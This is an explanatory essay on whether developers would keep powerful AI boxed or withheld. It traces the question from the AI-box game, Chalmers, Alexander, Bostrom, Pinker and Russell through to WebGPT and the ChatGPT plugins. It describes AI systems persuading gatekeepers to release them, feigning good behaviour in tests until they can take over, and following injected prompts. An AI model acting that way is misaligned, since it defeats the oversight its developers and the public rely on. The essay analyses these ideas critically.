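# The assumption that developers would deploy powerful AI cautiously, and how explainers of AI risk revised it

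## The objection that careful developers would keep powerful AI under control

A common reply to the argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity is that nobody able to build a dangerous AI would be foolish enough to release it. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson gave a short version while closing the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*, which he moderated. He told the audience that he had called himself fearless of AI because he could always unplug or shoot a machine that got out of hand. Then he heard a podcast guest discuss the usual refinement of this idea, which is to keep the AI in a box. The guest said that it gets out every time. Tyson came to agree, because something so much smarter than he was could find an argument that made him want to open the box, much as people can lure a wary chimpanzee into a room with a banana.

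Tyson had changed his mind only about the box, which he no longer believed would hold a powerful AI. Nobody raised the question of whether its developers would bother to put it in one.

The newcomer's reply works only if careful handling is enough to keep a dangerous AI harmless and developers would handle it carefully. The second condition is the *caution assumption*, the belief that developers of powerful AI would isolate it, restrict access to it and withhold it if it were dangerous.

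Experts have also assumed that developers would be cautious. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) quotes Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI and was then Meta's chief AI scientist: "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." A developer can follow this rule only after discovering the danger, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, found that tests before release do not reliably predict how risky a model will be in use. LeCun also pictured a single sensible developer, but if one developer decides not to build a system, others can still build it.

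### Isolation, restricted access and withholding

The caution assumption bundles together three predictions about what a developer would do.

- *Isolation*, or boxing, means running an AI system with no connection to the outside world except a few supervised channels. A plain example is a computer in a locked room with no network cable, where two engineers type questions at a single terminal and a colleague checks every answer before it leaves the room.
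- *Restricted access* means letting only chosen people or organisations use a system that stays on the developer's computers. A company might give fifty hospital laboratories a password to its drug-design model and turn everybody else away.
- *Withholding* means deciding not to release a finished system at all, or not yet. A company might complete a model, find that it can guide a beginner through making a weapon, and shelve it.

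A developer can do any one of these without the others. It can test a model in isolation and release it to the public the next day. It can also refuse all outside customers while its own staff run the model on machines with full internet access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know especially little about systems that companies use only internally, so a model withheld from the public may be in heavy use without outsiders knowing. Even a developer that intends to restrict access needs security that can prevent theft. The same report found no confirmed public case of model theft as of December 2025, but it judged that security at some companies may not stop the most capable attackers.

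Isolation, restricted access and withholding also differ in how visible they are to outsiders, which affects any attempt to check whether developers are as cautious as assumed. The public can see when a model launches and, usually, who may sign up to use it, but learns that a model was shelved only if the company announces it. Counting releases will therefore make developers look somewhat less cautious than they are, while counting announcements of restraint will make them look more cautious, since companies have reason to publicise their good behaviour.

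### What early writers could see

Much of the older discussion of these points is in *explainers*, which are texts, talks or FAQs that set out the case for AI risk to people outside the field and answer their usual objections. People writing explainers between about 2000 and 2016 had very little evidence to draw on.

Developers had *narrow AI*, meaning systems that perform one task or a few very similar ones. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a Facebook post in which LeCun listed the achievements of the day: a $30 toy that could beat its owner at chess, and programs that could identify obscure plants, answer questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, play Go better than most people or pick out a face among millions. None of these systems could do another's task. On Tyson's panel two years later, John Giannandrea of Google said that a child who learns chess can also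 play tic-tac-toe, while Google's Go program could not unless engineers programmed it to. Ruchir Puri of IBM added that a computer needed roughly 750 pictures of a cat to recognise one, while his daughters had needed only one picture. Scott Alexander wrote in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) that no AI in the world would pass a first-grade reading comprehension test.

The people building such systems mostly worked in small research groups, and none of them sold a general AI to the public. OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT years later, in late 2022. By early 2026 almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

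A writer in 2005 who wanted to describe a dangerous AI had to imagine the circumstances around it as well as the machine itself. The natural picture was a single system that appears one day in a single laboratory, where a few programmers make one momentous decision about whether to let it out. With no subscribers waiting for the next version and no rival with a launch date, it was easy to suppose that the programmers would choose well.

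### Language models, and who holds the weights

*Language models* made this picture obsolete. Developers train these AI models on large amounts of text to write, translate, summarise and answer questions, rather than programming in rules of grammar or facts about the world. Training begins with a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called the model's *weights*. The network predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, and when a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that later predictions improve. The first and most expensive stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in further rounds, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.

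Training produces a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Most users never have access to the file. When someone asks ChatGPT a question, the text goes to computers that OpenAI controls, which run the model and send back an answer. OpenAI can record or block the exchange, fix the model overnight, or close the user's account.

The alternative is *open weights*, in which the developer publishes the file and anyone can download, run and alter the model. The model runs on the user's own machine, so the developer can't see how it is used. Users can also train the model a little further, or fine-tune it, to remove the safeguards that made it refuse harmful requests. Websites that host such files can delete their own copies, but not the copies that people have already made.

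The *International AI Safety Report 2026* arranges the possibilities on a scale, most of which appears below. An API (application programming interface) lets one piece of software send requests to another.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example | Can the developer end that access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) | There is none to end |
| Hosted | Use the model through one particular app or website | Midjourney v7 | Yes |
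| API | Send requests from the outsider's own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Yes |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model to a special purpose | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Yes |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | No |

A place near the top of this table doesn't prove caution, since a company may keep its weights secret simply because they were expensive to produce and a competitor would like to have them. At the bottom of the table, where the weights are public, the developer can no longer restrict access to that model or withhold it, whatever it later learns about the dangers, and each user decides whether to run it in isolation.

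### Forecast, quotation, concession and advice

Old texts about AI risk often describe sealed rooms and vigilant guards, but their writers did not necessarily expect developers to use such precautions. A writer can bring the assumption of caution into a text in four ways, and only one is a prediction that developers will be cautious.

LeCun predicted in a Facebook post that machines could take over the world only if developers made "many stupid engineering mistakes" and had no regard for safety at all, as if someone had built a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes. He marked the post as not entirely serious, but Muehlhauser takes that label to cover LeCun's proposal to build a second AI that would hunt down the first, and treats the remarks about risk as sincere. The psychologist Steven Pinker made much the same prediction in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, where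 he found it absurd that people brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI would give it control without testing it.

LeCun repeated his forecast after chatbots had reached the public. In his TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*, he compared the fear of AI to the fear that engineers would build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people aboard without testing it, and hope for the best. "Of course, that would be stupid," he said. The magazine's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died during the trial and error that made today's airliners safe. The history of aviation is therefore good evidence that engineers eventually make a dangerous technology safe, but it gives little reason to think they keep the public from using it until then.

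In other texts, an objector makes the assumption. Yudkowsky (2002), an early writer on the dangers of AI, opens a page with a dialogue in which one speaker asks why the builders should not keep their AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to the original programmers, until they are sure it is safe. The second speaker, who stands for Yudkowsky, answers that an AI smarter than any human would talk its way out. He offers to prove it by playing the AI in a private chat of at least two hours, and to pay the sceptic $10 for refusing to let him out.

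In his rules for this game, Yudkowsky grants the same assumption for the sake of argument. Players must suppose that one gatekeeper has sole power to release the AI. Yudkowsky notes that where security is poor, a real AI might only need to persuade a cleaner who carries a phone, but he excludes such escapes from the game so that he can argue about the harder case, in which developers are careful.

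*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It to which Yudkowsky contributed, describes another concession from about fifteen years earlier. The answer then was that developers could of course stop an AI from affecting the world by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. But such an AI is "safe but useless", and its builders want cures and inventions from it. Suppose they let it speak to one person, Alice. To get the inventions, she has to carry out steps that she does not fully understand, and the AI can then act in the world through her. This type of argument assumes that developers take every precaution and tries to show that the AI would be dangerous anyway. The argument is no weaker if real developers take fewer precautions, because the AI could then cause harm more easily.

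The remaining use is *advice to developers*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, states that developers of open-weight models should not release them without evaluating the risks. Nobody would read this as a prediction that they never will. This mistake is easier to make with older, looser writing, and *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Pinker, 2019) is an example. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had warned about badly designed AI and had also listed five reasons for optimism about managing the risk. Pinker accused him of a "two-step" in which he first imagined a technology without safeguards, then announced that it must have them. "Well, yes; that's the point," Pinker wrote. His objection holds if engineers install safeguards as a matter of course, since Russell's warning would then describe a machine that nobody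 is going to build. But people also say "we must have safeguards" when the safeguards do not exist yet and somebody has to pay for them. Pinker treated a list of work to be done as a reason to think the fears were ill-conceived.

Mistakes of this kind lead readers to judge old texts too harshly or too generously. Alexander's FAQ describes a superintelligence kept in a cave and surrounded by carefully trained experts. Alexander grants the cave for the sake of argument while answering an objector, then introduces a less responsible team that does not use one. Someone who knows how companies behaved after 2022 may nonetheless read the passage and think him naive. Readers make the opposite mistake when they defend a failed forecast by treating it as advice. LeCun offered "You just don't build it" as a reason not to worry, so it should be judged by what engineers do, even if it sounds wise as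 a rule for them.

A fairer complaint against the texts that only quoted or conceded the assumption is that they spent many pages on whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement and left little room for whether developers would confine it at all. The web page with the concrete and Alice comes close to admitting this. It now describes the idea of laboratories keeping advanced AI in a box as "rather quaint", and presents its old replies as a record of how people argued when AI was a matter for thought experiments. A reader who learned the subject from those replies could easily have expected developers to keep advanced AI confined.

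## What explainers and sceptics said about developers before 2020

In the best-known explainers from before 2020, writers rarely predicted that developers would keep a powerful AI isolated from the outside world. Objectors usually proposed isolation, and the writers accepted it for the sake of argument. The people who firmly predicted that developers would be cautious thought the risk was small. A few writers who took the risk seriously were already saying that money and rivalry would push developers to put powerful systems into use.

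### Yudkowsky's game

The sceptic in Yudkowsky's 2002 dialogue proposes sealed hardware but does not predict that anyone will use it. When Yudkowsky played the game with real people, he chose similar opponents, accepting only those who advocated a box as part of their own plan for handling superhuman AI and who said they could not imagine an AI persuading them to let it out. Both sides were arguing about whether a box would work if somebody used one.

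By the time Yudkowsky wrote up the rules, he had played twice, for $10 and then $20, and both gatekeepers had let him out. He calls these results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even hundreds of games would be weak evidence about a real laboratory, because the rules exclude both the strictest and the sloppiest things that developers might do. Until the agreed time is up, a gatekeeper may not arrange to destroy the AI's hardware as soon as it argues for its freedom, though a nervous laboratory might do so. The AI's player also doesn't win if the gatekeeper accepts a complex blueprint for a nanoscale factory, or allows an "input-only" internet connection that can still send requests to websites. Yudkowsky writes that a real AI could obviously use such openings to escape, but he excluded them for the same reason he excluded the cleaner with a phone.

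He did list variants for anyone with more time. In one, the gatekeepers form a committee and the AI can talk to each member secretly. Any member can free the AI, though only the whole committee is authorised to. This variant would have begun to test how an organisation behaves, but in 2002 it was only a suggestion.

### Chalmers's sealed simulation

The philosopher David Chalmers described a more elaborate precaution in a 2009 talk. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a report of the talk by the blogger dw2, lists his rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no external input, go slow, and permit "no red pills", a reference to the pill that lets people out of a simulation in the film *The Matrix*. Chalmers wanted the whole singularity, a runaway process in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, to take place inside the simulation, where people could control its effects.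 According to dw2, he argued that this was both the most plausible and the safest route to vastly superhuman AI. The claim that it was the most plausible route is a prediction about how developers would work, whatever their motives.

Chalmers had become much less confident by the time he published the argument in 2010. He now thought a perfectly sealed simulation was impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI is no use to people who cannot observe it, and observing it lets information out. A superhuman AI that wanted to leave would almost certainly escape. He still recommended simulations for the early, weaker systems. Developers could watch these in many environments, keep the bad systems inside, and gradually give the good ones access to the world, beginning with limited communication. He also thought that switching off a simulation with conscious inhabitants would be a form of genocide,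 so he suggested slowing down its clock instead.

He wrote that it was far from clear that people would be in a position to impose such limits, and that financial, intellectual or military competition might lead them to ignore the limits. He then largely set aside whether people would take precautions and asked which ones would be good. In a footnote he recalled discussing the matter with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, who agreed that the American government would not try to prevent the creation of superhuman AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to create it first.

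Chalmers's proposals are therefore advice, and he had already noted why developers might not take it. He nearly always writes about what "we" should do, as if one group would be watching the simulation and deciding when to open it, although the cadets had seen that there might be several groups, each afraid of the others.

### "Possibly safe but definitely useless"

Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* is harder to classify because its picture of developers changes from one answer to the next. When he explains how an AI could do harm through computers, he asks, "AlphaGo was connected to the Internet – why shouldn't the first superintelligence be?" AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, had just beaten a champion Go player. Alexander predicts that developers will not isolate a superintelligence, based on the fact that DeepMind had not isolated AlphaGo.

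His answer about the speed of progress also describes people acting without caution. He imagines that Google builds a human-level AI and that the Chinese government, which ran the world's fastest supercomputer at the time, transfers the program to that machine. He thinks the government "will probably be interested in finding out" whether two hundred times the computing power would make the AI far cleverer.

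Alexander introduces careful developers through an objector, who asks whether "sufficiently paranoid researchers" could deny the AI even this much power. The objector would cut the internet connection, remove the loudspeakers (Alexander has just wondered whether some pattern of buzzes and hums could hypnotise people) and let in only staff trained in caution. These precautions are modelled on underground laboratories where people in containment suits study dangerous viruses.

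Alexander first replies that people can no more judge what a superintelligence could do from such a room than lions could judge whether nuclear weapons are possible. He then supposes that the room is secure, which leaves its owners with an AI that is "possibly safe but definitely useless". They built it to do things like cure cancer, but to use a cure it gave them, they would have to mass-produce a chemical it designed and inject it into millions of people. The AI would then have reached the outside world without breaching the room.

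If people act on what the AI tells them, the isolation has failed, and if they ignore what it tells them, they might as well not have built it. Chalmers's point about the leakproof simulation and the later story of Alice present the same dilemma. It works well against perfect isolation, but usefulness comes in degrees, and a cancer drug is a convenient example for Alexander. A mathematical proof is useful too, and a simple program can check it line by line, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. A developer could keep an AI isolated and take out only results that can be checked this way. The reply leaves open how much good that would do, and whether a developer would be content with it.

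People who build a superintelligence to cure diseases have a strong motive to open the cave, so one would expect many of them to do so. Alexander does not draw this conclusion but supposes that the AI "sits inert in its cave", then considers the other teams that will build one. He notes that only about ten years passed between the computer Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov and equally strong chess programs on everyone's laptop. In his story the first twenty teams keep their superintelligences locked up, and the twenty-first is "a little less responsible". Even this is generous to developers, since it assumes that twenty teams in a row would give up a cure for cancer.

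### An AI that passes its tests

Alexander's FAQ treats testing in much the same way. The objector asks whether developers could test a weak or human-level AI before it became superintelligent, and Alexander answers, "Yes, but it might not work."

His example is an AI whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can, and which expects to become superintelligent later. If it tried to seize more computers immediately, it would probably fail, and its handlers would reprogram it before it had calculated very many digits. It could calculate far more by working quietly until its handlers trusted it enough to let it grow stronger, and taking over then. So the AI behaves well while it is being tested.

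A test can also mislead when the AI is not pretending. An AI with only human abilities that is ordered to cure cancer has no better option than to become a doctor or go into research, as a person would. Developers who see it hard at work cannot tell whether it has understood what they meant, is sincere now but ready to do something terrible once it has the power, or is trying to win their trust. Watching the same behaviour more closely will not separate these cases, although inspecting the machine's inner workings might. Alexander does not discuss developers who skip the test, or who get a bad result and carry on.

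### How much an "even if" argument proves

Like the Alice story, Yudkowsky's game and Alexander's answers are meant to show that the AI would still be dangerous even if developers did everything the objector suggests. A writer who argues this way does not have to find out which precautions developers will take. This was convenient in 2002, and still in 2016, because nobody had a powerful AI yet and so nobody could observe how developers would handle one.

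A little arithmetic makes the limits of the argument clearer. Let *c* be the probability that developers are careful, *a* the chance of catastrophe if they are careful, and *b* the chance if they are not. The overall chance of catastrophe is

*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*.

As long as *b* is at least as large as *a*, this sum can't fall below *a*, whatever the value of *c*. So the "even if" argument is valid, but it only provides a minimum. Suppose *a* is 10% and *b* is 60%. The overall chance is 10% if developers are certain to be careful, 35% if they are equally likely to be careful or careless, and 60% if they are certain to be careless. A reader who accepts the argument learns that the danger is at least 10%, but not whether it is closer to 10% or to 60%.

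The gap is worse for readers who reject the argument. Someone who is sure that no AI could get past a determined gatekeeper or deceive a thorough tester will set *a* at zero. The sum then shrinks to (1 − *c*) × *b*, and all the remaining risk comes from careless developers. With the same invented figure for *b*, a 90% chance of careful developers still leaves a 6% chance of catastrophe. The "even if" argument was therefore least useful to the people it was meant to convince, who trusted that an AI could be contained and had not asked whether developers would try to contain it.

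The condition that *b* is at least as large as *a* is also plausible, but not obviously true. Developers who put weak systems into use early may learn from small failures they would never have seen in a sealed laboratory.

### Writers who expected pressure to deploy

*Superintelligence* (2014), the book by Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom that Alexander loosely adapted for his FAQ, did describe the circumstances in which developers would run their tests. In Bostrom's story, large industries have a stake in AI, governments regard it as vital to their economies and armed forces, and eminent scientists have built their careers on it. People debate safety and ethics, but the work was always going to continue, because researchers have pursued human-level AI for most of a century and will not stop when they are about to succeed. They evaluate the AI carefully in a sandbox, a closed environment for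 trying out software, and it behaves well. But the AI cooperates only while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough to win, a change Bostrom calls the *treacherous turn*.

These developers test their AI and are not reckless, but they have so much invested that it is hard to imagine them treating a good result with suspicion. Alexander's shorter answer about testing includes the deceptive AI but omits the industry around it. People who met the idea there learned that a test could mislead developers, but not why developers might be eager to believe it.

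The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) presented the treacherous turn as Bostrom's response to an obvious criticism of his case for doom, and warned that the view had "profound epistemic costs". For example, if a safe AI and a treacherous one would both behave well in the sandbox, developers can learn very little by watching, and a sceptic may fairly ask what evidence could ever reassure Bostrom. His remarks about industries and careers don't have this problem, because anyone can look up how much money a company has committed and what it did when a test went badly.

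A year later, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made pressure to use AI an explicit premise. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a technical report for Bostrom's institute, Drexler (2015) described the situation he thought people should prepare for. He assumed that AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, that nobody could see how it worked inside, that no adequate solution to the dangers was ready, and that "ongoing pressures" for applications would ensure wide use of superintelligence anyway. He pointed to the momentum of competitive research and to the possible gains in profit, knowledge, health and "perhaps even genuine security". He concluded that it would be unwise to assume that nobody would apply superintelligence.

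Drexler therefore looked for less risky uses of superintelligence. He proposed that developers have an AI build the most compact system that could still learn, with compactness measured by minimum description length (MDL). This would remove most of the system's knowledge of the world. Developers could then teach separate copies one narrow specialty each, such as proving theorems or designing aircraft, and keep subjects like politics from them. People who give the "safe but useless" reply overlook this middle ground.

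Drexler predicted that strong pressure would lead developers to use powerful AI, which raises doubts about whether they would take the extra steps he advised. He noted that some of these steps, such as saving backups and separating knowledge from learning ability, were already normal practice in the field. That would make his method easier to adopt, but a stripped-down specialist system would still have to compete with a rival's unrestricted one.

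### Pinker's case for trusting institutions

The best-developed prediction of caution came from a sceptic. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay for the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, Pinker called the usual disaster scenarios "self-refuting". He argued that they require brilliant builders who skip testing, an idea he had mocked before, and an AI that is clever enough to rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what its makers meant. He then explained why he expected engineers to test their systems.

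Pinker attributes engineers' caution to a history of safety reform rather than to unusual wisdom. At the start of the twentieth century, Western societies tolerated shocking rates of death and mutilation in factories, homes and transport. As people came to value human life more, governments and engineers used accident statistics to introduce many regulations, devices and design changes. Death rates from such accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks, and often by 99%. Some rules are now ludicrously strict, such as those against using a mobile phone near a petrol pump, and Pinker takes even these as signs of a society obsessed with safety. Given this history, he finds it strange to imagine engineers suddenly handing the physical world to untested machines.

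He also argues that people often decline to use the powers that technology gives them. Rich countries have long been able to install a government camera in every bar and bedroom, but they have not done so because democratic governments lack both the will and the means to force such surveillance on people who are used to saying what they want. Many of the harshest governments have backward technology. On this view, what people do with a machine depends on norms and laws, and a writer who considers only what the machine makes possible will keep predicting disasters that do not happen.

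Pinker added to the case in a June 2020 debate with Stuart Russell. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the transcript. Pinker argued that customers can refuse a badly behaved product. If an iPhone whined and disobeyed as its battery ran down, he said, "We wouldn't buy one." He also thought that societies can be too fearful, and gave nuclear power and genetically modified crops as examples of useful technologies that fear had held back.

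This argument is much stronger than LeCun's appeal to common sense, because regulators and customers can restrain even a developer who lacks it. Anyone who predicts reckless deployment ought to explain why the pressures that made factories and cars safer would not do the same for AI.

But this history has the same weakness as LeCun's comparison with airliners. Engineers learned from accident statistics, so accidents had to happen first, and they happened with machines that people were already using. The improvement took most of a century. A first accident that nobody could reverse would leave no time for this kind of learning. Pinker would presumably answer that developers build AI in small steps, like any other technology, testing it before use and constantly adjusting it, so early failures will be small. That may be right, but it is a claim about the pace of AI progress, and a good safety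 record in other industries cannot establish it.

Pinker's examples of safeguards also differ in whom they protect. In his 2019 email, he wrote that even his Cuisinart, a food processor, has a safety guard, and in the debate he listed the parts that designers add to a car besides the engine, including brakes and a catalytic converter. Buyers want blade guards and brakes for their own protection. A catalytic converter mainly protects everyone else, and carmakers adopted it because governments limited exhaust fumes. If the worst dangers of AI fall on people who neither make it nor buy it, developers' good sense and customers' wishes will not be enough, and Pinker's prediction will depend on regulators acting in time.

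### Russell's replies

Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), answered that a working culture of safety consists of people pointing out possible failures and finding ways to prevent them, so it makes little sense to cite that culture as a reason for not pointing them out. He added that the same advanced culture had produced Chernobyl, Fukushima and runaway global warming. He also warned about the standard way of building an AI, which was to give it a fixed objective, because people are unable to specify such an objective completely and correctly. If he was right, developers could follow the normal practice of their field and still build something dangerous.

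In the Future of Life Institute debate, Pinker said that giving an untested AI control of the planet's infrastructure was so "self-evidently moronic" that he did not worry that engineers needed a warning. But he allowed that he had perhaps overestimated the AI community's common sense. Russell thought the community was now going through the process a safety culture requires. A former president of the field's main professional association had recently written in a letter that everyone had thought Russell was nuts five years earlier, but that he had been right. If the letter is a fair guide, researchers were becoming more careful partly because of warnings that Pinker found unnecessary.

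Russell also doubted how much testing could achieve. Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a fault that gave wrong answers in some cases. A superhuman AI would be much harder to test, because developers would need to know how the whole world would turn out once the AI began to act in it. This is another "even if" argument, since Intel had been careful. It gives reason to doubt that testing will make an AI safe, but not that developers will test it.

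Russell was also fairly hopeful about how people would behave. He did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He said there would probably be early warnings, and that if nobody could solve the problem, "we would probably put very strong restrictions on further development". So he too expected caution, but from society as a whole and only after warning signs.

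In the Future of Life Institute debate, Russell and Pinker explained the continued use of fossil fuels differently. Russell borrowed a comparison from the inventor Danny Hillis, who likens the fossil fuel industry to an AI with a badly chosen objective. On this view, the companies pursue profit, and they outwitted the people who warned of the consequences a hundred years ago. Pinker offered the simpler explanation that people like energy, fossil fuels are the most convenient source of it, and "no one has had to pay for the external damage they do".

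Pinker's explanation is probably better than Russell's, but it also weakens Pinker's own position more. He had called the AI scenarios self-refuting because they seemed to need foolish developers. In his explanation, sensible people go on doing something dangerous for decades because they get the benefits and most of the damage falls on others, which means a disaster could come about without foolish developers.

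Russell finished by recalling an exchange with LeCun on Facebook. LeCun had told him that there was no real risk, since only someone "extremely stupid" would give a powerful system an incorrect objective and then use it across the world. Russell asked whether he meant something like optimising click-through, which means choosing what to show people by how likely they are to click on it. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped using click-through years ago and, when Russell asked why, said that it was the incorrect objective.

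This is Russell's own retelling, and software that picks posts for a news feed is far less capable than a superintelligence. Facebook did correct the mistake, which fits Pinker's account of constant adjustment. But it did so only after using the system on the public, even though some of the world's best AI researchers, including LeCun, worked there at the time.

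## Testing in isolation, and products connected to the internet

By December 2021, about a year before it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI had a language model browsing the live web. This prototype, WebGPT, was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI researchers had trained further to look up answers to questions. VentureBeat reported that Meta's BlenderBot 2.0 and Google's LaMDA also sent queries to the web. But the WebGPT researchers wrote down what could go wrong, so their paper gives a good view of how a developer reasoned about isolation once it had a general language model.

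### WebGPT's text browser

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, built a text-only web browser for a language model. At each step the model received a summary that included the question and part of the current page, and replied with one command from a short list, such as searching Microsoft's Bing, following a link, scrolling, quoting a passage, or stopping to write the answer. It learned from about 6,000 examples of people doing the same task and about 21,500 comparisons in which people judged which of two answers was better. People preferred the best model's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

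The researchers connected GPT-3 to the web to make its answers more truthful. The model tended to invent facts, and people can check an answer much more easily when it includes quotations from web pages. The earlier assumption that developers would test AI in isolation left out this safety reason for connecting a model to the internet.

The researchers also explained how live access could go wrong during training. One method they tried was reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If the browser had allowed form-filling, they wrote, the model could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer. Even if no human demonstrator had done this, training would probably reinforce the behaviour once the model happened to try it.

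The WebGPT researchers judged the risk of giving their model web access to be very low. It could only send searches and follow existing links, and it seemed far too weak to use these actions to do anything more. For the dangers of much more capable models, they cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They concluded that the more capable a model is, the heavier the burden of proof should be on anyone who wants to connect it to the web, "even at train time". They did not specify who should judge such a proof, or how strong it would have to be. In its post about WebGPT, OpenAI added that it was working on internal safeguards.

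On a forum where people discuss AI risk, a reader who knew the old argument about boxes quoted OpenAI's description and asked whether the company had let GPT "out of the box". One person replied that OpenAI had no AI powerful enough for this to matter. Another said yes, and explained that following a link sends the website a GET request, which asks for a page and, under the web's technical standards, should change nothing on the site. Many sites break this rule, so browsers that fetched links in advance sometimes logged people out or deleted their files. WebGPT's browser was also very close to the "input-only" connection that Yudkowsky had ruled out of his game because it made escape too easy.

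The same discussion led to the conclusion that anyone who talks about boxing should admit that the organisations likely to build powerful AI do not practise it. That claim is too broad to rest on one weak prototype, especially since OpenAI had thought about which actions to allow and kept the list short. OpenAI's next step is better evidence, because it involved a much more capable model and paying customers.

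### The ChatGPT plugins

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT in *ChatGPT plugins* on 23 March 2023, the same month it released its GPT-4 model. A plugin connects the chatbot to an outside tool or service. Its developer writes a description of what the service can do and how to call it, and ChatGPT receives this description along with the conversation when a user switches the plugin on. The model can then send requests to the service when they seem useful for what the user has asked. Twelve outside organisations built the first plugins, including the travel site Expedia, the grocery service Instacart and the workplace messaging service Slack. OpenAI ran two more itself and published the code for a third.

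| Tool | What ChatGPT could do with it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Search with Bing, open pages and read them | GET requests only, so no submitting forms |
| Code interpreter | Write and run programs, work on files that the user uploads | No internet access for the programs; a cap on resources |
| Retrieval | Search a person's or organisation's files, notes and emails | No effects outside the conversation |
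| Outside companies' plugins | Use those companies' services, for example to order food | The user chooses which to switch on and must ask for the action |

OpenAI substantially limited the browser and the code interpreter. ChatGPT could read about a flight in its browser but could not fill in the airline's booking form. A program it wrote could analyse a spreadsheet but could not send the results anywhere. OpenAI acknowledged that restricting the browser to GET requests removed only some of the risk. It also said that cutting off the internet made the code interpreter less useful, and called this "the right initial tradeoff". The word "initial" suggests that the company expected to loosen the restriction later. OpenAI first gave access to a small number of developers and subscribers.

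OpenAI had also employed a *red team*, people who try to make a system misbehave before its release. The team found that without safeguards, plugins could send fraudulent emails and spam, get around safety restrictions, or carry out *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them instead of its user's.

Some outside testers wanted OpenAI to wait before connecting its models to the internet. For *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the 50 experts who had tested GPT-4 and found that they shared a concern about connecting such models to outside sources. Andrew White, a chemical engineer, had got GPT-4 to propose a new nerve agent. With plugins that supplied scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers, the chatbot also found a place to make it. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, asked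 what would happen if a chatbot could post private information online or get into a bank account, and called for much more robust evaluations "before we let AI wield the power of the internet".

OpenAI used the testers' findings to block results like White's before the public launch, and many of the testers told Murgia that its assessment had been rigorous. The company tested its system, as Pinker had expected developers to do. When the tests turned up dangers, it added safeguards and launched gradually, but it did not treat the dangers as a reason to leave the model unconnected to the internet.

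### Zapier, and what the limits covered

One of the first twelve plugins came from Zapier, whose software links other programs together so that, for instance, an order in a web shop can add a line to a spreadsheet and send an email. According to the newsletter *What Did OpenAI Do This Week?* (2023), the plugin let ChatGPT perform more than 50,000 actions in over 5,000 apps, including writing and updating as well as searching.

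OpenAI had restricted its own tools one at a time, but what ChatGPT could affect depended on all the tools a user had switched on. ChatGPT's browser could not submit a form, but ChatGPT could change records in the user's other software through Zapier. The remaining protection was that the user had to enable the plugin and ask for the action. Yudkowsky's rules had left the decision to release the AI to a single wary gatekeeper, whereas each customer now made a small version of that decision, usually to get some task done.

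Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes long commentaries on AI, made much the same criticism at the time. He accepted that the restrictions on code and browsing had some effect, but only while nobody used a different plugin to get around them. He also thought that the red team had found a great many problems while looking for the wrong kind, and that people could reasonably doubt OpenAI's commitment to safety. (One of his readers put part of the blame on the people who had spent years arguing that boxes would not work.)

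But Mowshowitz conceded that developers could already connect GPT-4 to anything they liked. Through OpenAI's paid API, a programmer could write software that passed the model's replies to a browser or an email account and fed the results back. He expected plugins to make this easier for people who cannot program, and to encourage bad habits. At first he assumed that OpenAI was only giving the model written instructions for each plugin. Then he learned from Wolfram, one of the partner companies, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to recognise when to use the Wolfram plugin. Outside programmers could not easily do that, so he called the change substantially stronger than anything they could improvise, though he still doubted that it was a large fundamental shift.

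His concession is more important than his criticism, because it means models in use were no longer isolated even before the plugins arrived. Once a developer lets other people's software send requests to its model, those people decide what to connect the model to. The developer can still cut customers off, but it can't keep the model isolated while selling access this way.

OpenAI could still withdraw a connection that it ran itself. Fortune (2023) reported that the company released a browsing feature in June and quickly pulled it because the feature was bypassing paywalls and privacy settings. By October OpenAI was bringing it back on a wide scale.

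### Why a connected model is worth more

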